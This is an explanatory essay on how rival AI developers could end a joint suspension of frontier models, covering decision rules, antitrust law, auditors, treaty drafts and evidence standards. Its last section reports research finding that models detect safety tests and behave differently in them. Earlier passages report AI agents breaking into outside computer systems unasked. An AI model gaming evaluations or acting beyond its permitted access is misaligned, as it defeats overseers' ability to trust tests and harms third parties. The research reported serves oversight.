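# Restarting AI systems after a joint suspension: who decides, on what evidence, and who goes first

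## What a joint suspension is and why its ending has to be agreed in advance

A joint suspension is an agreement between two or more rivals to stop running or developing certain AI systems, each on condition that the others stop too. The rivals may be companies or the states behind them. Proposals for joint suspensions concern frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The suspension is joint because a developer that stops alone loses its customers and its technical lead to competitors that continue. If all the rivals stop together, none falls behind, at least while the agreement holds.

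Public debate has focused far more on how rivals might begin a joint suspension than on how they would end it. Competitive pressure returns at the end, and it may be stronger than at the start because each party has lost revenue and suspects the others of preparing to restart. No competing frontier developers have publicly bound themselves to a joint suspension. Researchers have drafted schemes for coordinated pausing, but the direct evidence comes from individual companies stopping and restarting AI work, as with OpenAI's training pauses and the withdrawal of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The evidence on rivals restarting together comes from analogy with moratoria in other fields.

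### What can stop, and how quickly it restarts

A developer can switch off a service that people already use, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. It can stop using a model inside the company, especially for research on the next model, without customers noticing. Or it can delay training a new model.

A company that has kept its computers free can reopen a public AI service within hours, because the finished model is stored as a file of numerical weights and only has to be loaded. Everyone can see the service return, so a rival that has kept its own service ready can reopen it almost at once. Reopening early therefore helps a company mainly when its rival is not ready.

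Internal use can resume just as fast, but outsiders would have no way of telling that a company had put a model to work on its own research. Holding a new model back also slows research less than one might expect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, took a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI could speed up its own development, and added a wait before each new AI model could join internal research. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one on hold. The exact figures are only as reliable as the forecasting model, but the same reasoning would apply to any company that keeps its older models running.

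A training run takes weeks or months to produce anything a company can test or sell. The company that restarts first therefore gains nothing on the first day, but it gets a head start that a rival cannot close by hurrying, because the rival's own run will take about as long. A long halt to training also creates what the literature calls a compute overhang, in which computing power and methods accumulate during the pause and the parties can use all of them at once when it ends.

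Two quantities matter for any restart. The first-mover advantage on restart is the customers, revenue or technical lead a party gains by restarting before its rivals. The response time is how long a party needs to restart after learning that a rival has done so. For a public service kept on standby, this may be a few hours. For training, it is the length of a run, on top of the time it took to notice the rival's restart. Negotiators also use the term breakout time for how long a party that leaves the agreement would need to reach the prohibited capability.

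### What the agreement has to settle

Suppose two companies run rival AI assistants, A and B, and split a market of twenty million customers evenly. Testers discover that both assistants will guide a stranger through an attack on a hospital's computers. The companies switch off both services on the same evening and sign a one-page agreement to keep them off "until the problem is fixed". Three weeks later, A's engineers have a repair that passes A's own tests, but B's engineers need another ten days.

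A now has a strong reason to read the agreement generously, because it would run the only assistant on the market for ten days, and some of B's ten million customers would never return to B. B has an equally strong reason to find fault with A's tests. Both companies may be sincere, but the agreement they signed includes no way to settle the dispute.

A resumption condition specifies what must be true, or who must consent, before a suspended activity may start again. "Until the problem is fixed" is incomplete as a resumption condition, first because it doesn't specify who decides that the problem is fixed. That could be A alone, A and B together, an outside body or a government.

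The page also doesn't set a standard of evidence. The discovery about hospitals was the danger threshold, the finding that triggers a suspension. The safety threshold, the standard a system must meet before it may return, can be stricter. A and B might have to show only that their assistants now refuse this one attack, or that they refuse the whole family of attacks it belongs to. In industries such as nuclear power, operators demonstrate safety through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A's own test results might form part of a safety case, but they would probably not be enough for B.

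The companies also have to agree on the order of return. If each company may come back when it is ready, A gets its ten days alone. If both must come back together, A waits for B, and B has less reason to hurry. In a staged return, a system comes back in steps, by user group, function or volume, with a check before each step. This would let A start small while B catches up.

The last gap is the default rule, which sets what happens if nobody decides. If the suspension lapses after thirty days, a company that wants to restart need only stall until then. If it continues until both companies agree to end it, a company that prefers the suspension can hold the other in it. If the agreement leaves the rule out, each company will do whatever it believes the text allows.

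A and B should settle the terms for restarting when they sign, because neither can yet tell which of them will finish its repair first, and both can judge a rule on its merits. Three weeks later they know, and every proposed order of return favours one of them. Each also begins to wonder whether the other will wait. If both prepare to restart early because they fear the other will, the agreement can collapse before either has shown that its system is safe. This process is known as unravelling.

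A fair objection is that nobody can write a good test for a danger they do not yet understand. On the first evening, A and B did not know what a sound repair would look like, so a test fixed that night might have been too weak or impossible to pass. This is a reason not to fix the test in advance, but the parties can still choose the judge, the order of return and the default rule before they understand the repair.

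### Where commitments stood in late 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark in June 2026, is the most explicit account of a joint suspension from a company that might take part in one. Favaro and Clark were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. They argued that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. They thought verification would be harder than in arms control, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever carries on in secret "could inherit the lead". One laboratory could pause immediately, they thought, but that would mostly change who was in front. Anthropic expected that it would slow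 down or pause if the means of verification existed and other developers near the frontier did the same.

In Favaro and Clark's words, a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but they specified none of these. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* described Anthropic as short on specifics and quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call to slow down was genuine. A rival weighing Anthropic's conditional promise would also want to know that the company had already walked back an earlier internal pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous, as Quartz noted, citing Bloomberg.

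In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something milder than a suspension. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for slower growth in model capabilities but stated that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He was persuaded by AI's growing part in building its own successors and by an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Under his three-step plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would next agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

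Amodei proposed a slowdown, not a suspension, so his plan includes no restart. It does bear on who might judge one, since he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that a company had taken adequate time to make its models safe. He also warned, in a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), that if democracies slow down by more than their companies' lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. By that reasoning, the progress of a rival outside the agreement limits how long a slowdown can last, whatever the evaluators find.

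Rival executives endorsed the essay within nine hours of its publication on 12 September. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman went furthest. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, and that Altman saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, whereas Amodei thought some forms of coordination between competitors would require government support. As Berkowitz relays them, the endorsements didn't specify how long a slowdown would last, what test would end it or who would judge the result, and Berkowitz left open whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

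The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) accepted more definite duties, but no duty to stop. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Neither account mentions a term on pausing or resuming. The outside auditor could supply some of the evidence needed for a restart, but each company's own board has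 the final oversight, so if A and B were signatories, B would have no say in A's return.

In his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) included a measure with a definite end, but he first ruled out the larger step of stopping or pausing AI development. He called that step "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. His rejection of a pause fits uneasily with the June statement, in which Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. A company can want the option without wanting to use it, but other developers would have to decide which position to plan around.

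Instead of a pause, Amodei proposed a law that would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research on the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei said the delay could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Häggström quotes the commitment in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) and considers the delay hopelessly short.

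The 14-day wait ends automatically, and the wording Häggström quotes sets no test that a company must pass first. Each company's wait starts when it finishes a model, so if A finishes a month before B, A's wait also ends a month before B's, and A keeps its lead. That makes the rule easier for a leading company to accept, but it also means the rule is not a joint suspension. Anthropic's other measure has no fixed end date. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic would extend the delay if needed, and it alone would decide whether that was necessary.

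The closest approach to a suspension across rival companies concerned only cryptography research. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking and communications security agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt this work. Only a small team working closely with the agency would continue it after the halt, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause, but said it was unclear whether all of them had. By 8 December, the agency was disputing the reports of a request, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

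If the reports are right, the request gave a rudimentary answer to who may resume, namely a team working with the NSA. The published accounts give no condition for lifting the restriction. In their reply, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies announced no pause, and therefore no end to one. They confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said they had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from similar discoveries. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that on the same day the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, reminded the companies of their commitment under the White House Accord to act responsibly.

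The companies could have made the move to newer post-quantum standards a condition for resuming their restricted research. The weaknesses do not affect those standards, which rest on different mathematics, so much of the danger should pass as users move to them. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but their statement does not connect that date, or the wider migration, to the restrictions on their research.

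## Who decides that a suspension is over

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a detailed scheme for a joint suspension among AI companies and gives four possible answers to who ends it. The scheme begins with tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or helping to develop a biological weapon. A developer whose model fails stops training and deploying it. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models, because the same capability may emerge in them. The developer of the failed model investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes when the models reach a safety threshold.

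Under a voluntary pause, each developer decides for itself when the suspension is over. Under a pausing agreement, the developers sign a contract and decide together. With a mutual auditor, they all hire the same outside body and promise to resume only with its permission. Under a legal requirement, a regulator decides, based on an auditor's recommendation. Between states, a treaty body could take the regulator's place.

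### Each developer for itself

A voluntary suspension is the closest to current practice. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI had been forced to pause its own training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't need a rival's consent to pause, and under a voluntary suspension it would also be free to resume on its own.

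That freedom causes trouble once several developers have stopped. Alaga and Schuett expect that, without a commitment or a legal duty, developers whose own models did not fail will want to resume before the one whose model did. Suppose only A's assistant had helped with the attack on the hospital, and B had switched its own off because it was similar. B has no known fault to repair, and each day it operates while A is still paused wins it some of A's customers. B's engineers may believe their assistant is safe. But B stopped because a similar model might hide the same capability, so their belief is weak evidence until someone has checked B's model for it. B could also argue that its model was never similar enough to fall under the pause, since Alaga and Schuett leave the question of how to measure similarity to later research.

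### How voting rules change the risk of a mistake

Letting each party decide for itself would be risky even if none of them cared about money. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. They imagined a group of people with the same good intentions, any of whom can take some action alone. Each makes an imperfect estimate of the action's net benefit, and the action goes ahead if even one person judges it worthwhile. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is the one most likely to be too high, and the problem gets worse as the group grows.

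Suppose five developers have suspended systems that are still dangerous, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a restart safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%. If any one of them may restart on its own judgment, the chance of a wrong restart is therefore about 41%. If all five must agree, a wrong restart requires all five to err, and the chance falls to one in 100,000.

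Requiring unanimity can keep safe systems suspended. If each of the five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one objects and blocks the restart. A simple majority works well against both this error and the error of restarting dangerous systems, because at least three of the five developers would have to make the same mistake.

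| Votes needed to restart | Chance of restarting a dangerous system | Chance of blocking a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. Developers who wrongly block a safe system can vote again the next month, but they may be unable to undo the harm from releasing a dangerous one. If they judged afresh each month, requiring unanimity would block a safe system three times in a row in only 7% of cases, while letting any one developer restart would release a dangerous system within three months in 79% of cases. This favours requiring four or five votes when the possible harm is very large and waiting does little harm.

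These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent, which they would not be in practice. Frontier developers build similar models and may use the same tests, so all five could miss the same danger. If the five always reached the same verdict, every voting rule would have the same 10% error rate. Suppose instead that they share a single verdict half the time and judge independently the other half. Requiring unanimity rather than a simple majority would then reduce the chance of a wrong restart only from 5.4% to 5.0%, but would raise the chance of blocking a safe restart from 5.4% to 25%. In that case, developers would gain more by testing in different ways than by requiring more votes.

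Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that anyone able to act alone give weight to the judgement of the rest of the group. They suggested sharing evidence before acting or, where that is impossible, treating the others' restraint as evidence. If B is ready to return and four other developers with similar information are still waiting, B should ask what they have seen that it has not. The advice assumes that the others are waiting because they think the danger persists, but competitors may have different reasons to wait.

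### Who gains from delay

Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and that a leading developer might trigger one dishonestly to slow its competitors. The same motives apply when the parties decide whether to end a suspension. A developer that is behind and has few customers loses little while everyone's systems are switched off, and it can use the time to improve its methods if the agreement allows research to continue.

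The default rule determines how much that motive matters. Suppose a suspension continues until every party agrees to end it, and each week costs A $50 million but C, a laggard, only $2 million. C can then use a veto meant for safety to bargain for a better place in the market, for example by refusing to consent unless A agrees to a later return date. A would do better to accept than to wait, as long as the concession costs it less than the further delay.

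If the suspension lapses unless the parties renew it, the party in the lead has the advantage, since it need only stall until the renewal date. Short terms with regular renewal make sense where a false alarm is the main worry, because those who want to extend the suspension have to keep making their case. Where the danger is grave, a suspension that continues by default is safer, but the parties then need a way to overcome a veto on restarting. They could agree that if they reach no decision within a set period, such as 60 days, the question passes to someone else. Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement provides for an independent arbitrator, such as a panel of experts, to resolve conflicts.

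A contract also may not stop a developer that has lost the vote from restarting. Alaga and Schuett point out that courts in many jurisdictions cannot easily force a company to perform a contract, so the developer could choose to pay the penalty instead. They suggest large penalties tied to revenue. A fixed fine would become easier to afford as the market grew.

### The commercial whaling moratorium

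A suspension of commercial whaling has continued by default for four decades. The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, signed in 1946, created the International Whaling Commission to conserve whale stocks so that the industry could develop in an orderly way. The commission's members set catch limits by amending a schedule attached to the treaty. Each amendment needs three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, and a member can exempt itself by objecting within 90 days.

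In July 1982, after whalers had spent decades depleting one species after another, the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, for an amendment setting all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 seasons. The amendment needed 24 votes to pass. It promised continuing review and a comprehensive assessment "by 1990 at the latest", after which the commission would consider other limits. It did not specify what the assessment had to show or what would happen if members could not agree on new limits, so without an agreement the limits would stay at zero.

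The commission's scientists did produce a standard, the Revised Management Procedure. This formula calculates a safe catch from estimates of whale numbers and records of past catches, and it allows a smaller catch when the estimates are uncertain. The scientists tested it on simulated whale populations, including cases where the data were wrong. In 1993 the commission declined to adopt the procedure despite the scientific committee's unanimous recommendation, and the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned. The commission accepted it a year later but kept the ban, because members first wanted a wider scheme that included inspectors and observers. Talks on that scheme reached an impasse in 2006.

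By then the members disagreed about what the suspension was for. Whaling states regarded it as a pause until stocks could support a hunt. Several other governments opposed commercial whaling however many whales there were, so no stock estimate could change their votes. The ban had been hard to impose because it needed a three-quarters majority, and lifting it required the same majority. In 2006 the commission voted 33 to 32 for a declaration in favour of resuming commercial whaling, but a simple majority could not change the catch limits. In 2018 a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial hunting received 27 votes, with 41 against, when it needed 51 to pass.

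The states that wanted to hunt found other ways. Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union had all objected to the 1982 decision. Peru soon withdrew its objection, but Norway kept its own and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan gave up its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, then began hunting in 1987 under scientific permits, which the treaty lets each government issue for itself. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research. Iceland left the commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the ban, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Japan left on 30 June 2019, began commercial hunting in its own waters the next day, and ended its Antarctic hunt.

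Supporters of the moratorium can fairly say that catches fell far below their earlier levels and that most members never returned to whaling. But most members had no whaling industry waiting to restart, so they lost no sales when Norway or Japan resumed. A few departures would barely affect an agreement among whaling states but could end one among AI companies, because each developer would lose customers to any rival that left.

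The commission's members might have avoided part of the deadlock by agreeing in 1982 that hunting would resume once a stock met an accepted standard, unless three-quarters voted to continue the ban. A and B could adopt a similar rule for their test. Those who wanted to continue the suspension would then have to persuade the others that the test had missed something.

### Why competitors may not be free to vote

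Governments can lawfully vote on when whaling resumes, but competing companies that vote on when to resume selling their products may break antitrust law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without considering the justification.

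*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) assesses the legal risk of the different versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Voluntary pausing carries little risk, because no agreement exists. A formal pausing agreement might be illegal per se, since the parties promise to hold back products. A collective decision about resumption has the same problem, because a company that is ready to return stays out of the market until its competitors agree. The terms that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

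A court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic and falls on the general public. Even so, a company could face years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a prohibition similar to the Sherman Act's.

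On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, making subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs relied largely on Amodei's essay and the other executives' public replies on the same day. A signed clause on when everyone may restart would give future plaintiffs much stronger evidence of an agreement.

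Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, but officials were unreceptive. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. Speaking for himself, he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, because the combination could protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). When AI companies later approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, the administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

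As a more modest option, A and B may be able to submit their restart clause to the Justice Department before signing and ask for a business review letter, which would tell them whether the department expected to challenge it. A favourable letter would not stop subscribers from suing. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked unnamed antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, and some suggested a business review letter. One respondent objected that the agencies have neither the remit nor the expertise to weigh competition against safety.

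Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop once their models cross set capability thresholds, because obeying the law would not be a conspiracy. It would help if the same statute also named who decides when they can restart, so that the companies did not have to choose the date among themselves.

### A shared auditor

Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor came close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. One auditor would run the same tests on every model and apply the same thresholds. Its access to the models would also help it monitor whether developers were keeping to the pause.

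A single auditor removes the unilateralist's curse, since no developer can restart just because it is optimistic about its own system, but the decision then depends on one judgement. An auditor with the 10% error rate from the earlier example would wrongly clear a dangerous system 10% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a majority of five independent judges. Several auditors using different methods could recover some of that accuracy. Alaga and Schuett considered letting developers choose different auditors, and noted that more auditors might find more faults but would struggle to agree on a common danger threshold.

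Using the auditor would not solve the antitrust problem either, because one developer's failed test would still hold back another's product. Felstead does consider separate contracts with a shared auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement between developers.

Finding an auditor that every rival trusts may be harder still. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought only ARC Evals could do the job. That organisation is now METR, which evaluated the Hugging Face incident and has been suggested by Anthropic as a possible outside evaluator. Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that industry sceptics thought METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic disqualified it in the eyes of Anthropic's competitors. Olson also noted that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the companies' models. Even an honest auditor can fail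 to win every rival's trust, because a company that loses money on a ruling will look for signs of bias.

Rivals might be more willing to let an evaluator report what it finds than to let it decide when a suspension ends. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's September plan would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training processes. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. B might let METR report on A's repair and still want someone else to decide whether A could return.

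### Regulators and treaty bodies

Among the possible deciders in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, only a government regulator has democratic authority, and it can compel compliance from a company that would rather pay a contractual penalty. US agencies have already cleared one withdrawn model, Claude Fable 5, to return. Alaga and Schuett warn that companies might lobby for softer rules or capture the regulator, and that a government friendly to the industry might discourage enforcement. Existing and proposed laws are much clearer about how officials can stop a model than about how the stop would end.

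Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw the model from the market. It can first open a dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers adequate commitments then, the commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The article sets no test for lifting a restriction and no expiry date. The commission would presumably lift a restriction by a new decision. It would also deal with each provider separately, so the Act offers no procedure for several rivals to return together.

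*The strongest AI bills yet*, which the publication Transformer released in December 2026, describes two US proposals that would give the decision to a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. Both would let the government block dangerous models, but the term "dangerous" doesn't specify how much a developer would have to prove to have a block removed.

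Requiring approval matters most if the regulator does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a new model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it, so delay would hurt the developer. Under the proposal that gives the government only the power to block models, a model would stay available until the government acted. Neither proposal would override stronger state laws, so a state with a stricter rule might keep out a model that the federal regulator had cleared.

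In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted much more detailed rules for a suspension between states. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can proceed safely. Their treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. A technical body would run this system under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

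The technical body could propose higher limits, but either council member could veto them. The council's own decisions would require consensus, so the existing limits would stay if the members disagreed. This suits a treaty whose drafters fear extinction more than delay, because with two members and the 10% error rate used above, the council would wrongly relax a limit 1% of the time and wrongly refuse to relax one 19% of the time.

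The default is the opposite for emergency measures. The head of the technical body could change the limits at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either government could therefore end an emergency tightening by refusing to agree. The technical body could also order a worrying individual training run to pause until it judged the run safe to continue, and a run that broke the limits could resume only with its approval.

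Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions altogether, including a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), an expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. But they present these as conditions governments might choose, and leave the details open to debate. Governments that signed an agreement without settling the conditions would risk repeating the whaling commission's experience, with each side free to decide later what the suspension had been for.

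Leaving would be harder than it was for Japan. The draft AI treaty allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so a state that withdrew would lose that right. Members would restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties, and could impose sanctions or take stronger measures to disrupt a dangerous project. These threats might keep a smaller country in the treaty, but they would be less effective against the United States or China, because the treaty relies on those two governments to lead its enforcement.

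## What evidence should be enough to restart

A regulator or auditor with clear authority to end a suspension still needs a standard for judging the evidence. When A's engineers report that their assistant no longer helps strangers attack hospitals, they could mean that they have blocked one particular request, or that outside testers tried for a month to get around the fix and failed.

### What each kind of evidence shows

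Engineers normally start with the cause. They might find that A's assistant refused to plan an attack on a hospital but helped when a user split the same attack into harmless-looking steps. Until they know the cause, they can't tell whether a repair removed the fault or only hid it. Alaga and Schuett suggest investigating it during a pause with further tests of the model's behaviour and with interpretability research, which tries to explain that behaviour from the model's internal workings. But in 2023 they thought interpretability research was too slow to be practical during a pause. A may therefore have only a plausible explanation of the cause, in which case the rest of its evidence has to be stronger.

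A can then show that the original attack now fails. This evidence is necessary but weak, because the engineers knew the attack when they built the repair, and a filter that blocked only its exact wording would pass this test. Attacks that the repair team has never seen are a better test, especially if outsiders write them and can change their approach when one fails.

The incident may also have exposed only one of several related faults. If splitting a request into steps defeated the safeguard covering hospitals, it might also defeat those covering power grids or biological weapons. A should look for such faults, and so should B, because its assistant is similar. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a returning model may have to pass harder and more varied evaluations than the ones that led to its suspension.

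Limited real use should come last, since it exposes people to whatever the other tests missed. A company might reopen its system to 1% of its customers while staff watch for misuse. Real users try things that testers never thought of, so this evidence is hard to replace. But a month without detected misuse doesn't make up for not knowing what caused the original failure, because an attacker who knows how to trigger it may not have been among the 1%.

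### Why returning should be harder than staying in service

Suppose the parties test each assistant every week with 1,000 attempted attacks and suspend it if ten or more succeed. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would, by chance, fail this test in about 54% of weeks and pass in the rest. If a single pass were enough to restart it, the assistant would switch between running and suspended every couple of weeks even though it hadn't changed.

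Suppose a suspended assistant may return only if three or fewer attacks succeed. The faulty assistant would pass about 1% of the time. An assistant repaired to a 0.2% failure rate would pass about 86% of the time, and would then have only a one in 20,000 chance each week of triggering another suspension. The gap between the thresholds for suspension and return is similar to the gap between the temperatures at which a thermostat turns the heating on and off.

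The incident also justifies a stricter safety threshold. Suppose every safe system passes a certain test, as do 5% of unsafe ones. Before the incident, the parties might have put the chance that A's assistant was unsafe at 1%, and a pass would have lowered it to about 0.05%. After the incident, they might think A's repair is as likely to have failed as worked. A pass would then still leave a nearly 5% chance that the assistant is unsafe, and A would need three independent passes to get below 0.05%.

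This strictness can be unfair. An assistant that lets through six attacks in 1,000 could stay in service but could not return after a suspension, and A could reasonably complain if a newcomer launched a product with that score. Applying the stricter threshold to new models too would remove the complaint. Alaga and Schuett proposed no figures for either threshold and expected the decision-maker to need some discretion.

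### How many tests are enough

Many dangerous failures are too rare to show up in 1,000 attempts. If a system fails in a fraction p of sessions, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent sessions is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n sessions without a failure, the parties can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that its assistant fails in fewer than one in 100,000 sessions, A needs about 300,000 sessions without a failure. If one session fails, A needs about 475,000 in total.

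A limit of one failure in 100,000 sessions is not especially strict for a popular service. If each of A's ten million customers held one session a day, it would allow 100 failures a day. At that rate, ordinary use would supply 300,000 sessions in about 43 minutes, but A's service is switched off. Its engineers can use other AI models to simulate customers, but 300,000 variations on a few hundred scripts provide far less information than 300,000 real conversations. The formula assumes that the sessions are independent and resemble real use.

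A system that meets the required failure rate can easily fail such a test. If A's assistant fails on average once in 200,000 sessions, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 sessions without a failure. Even at one failure in a million, the chance is 74%. Parties that write "no failures in 300,000 sessions" into their agreement are in practice demanding a failure rate far below one in 100,000.

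Reopening to 1% of customers would produce 300,000 sessions in three days. If the true failure rate were one in 100,000, A should expect about three failures. That might be acceptable if staff could catch each failure before it did harm, but not if a single failure could be catastrophic.

Repeated testing creates the opposite danger, that an unsafe system passes by luck. If it has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, ten independent attempts give it a 40% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95^10). To keep that chance near 5% over ten attempts, the parties would need a test that an unsafe system passes only 0.5% of the time. They shouldn't ban retests, since A must be able to try again after a real improvement. But A could register every attempt beforehand and disclose every result, so B would know whether a pass came on the first try or the tenth.

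Developers can also learn to pass a test without making the system safer. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers may do this unintentionally, and cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Using new tests for each attempt would help.

### Models that recognise tests

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Models are increasingly able to tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. Shown one of each, a model would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did better than their predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*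 (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such ability to nearly the American level within months. A treaty between the two governments would therefore face the problem on both sides.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave better in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

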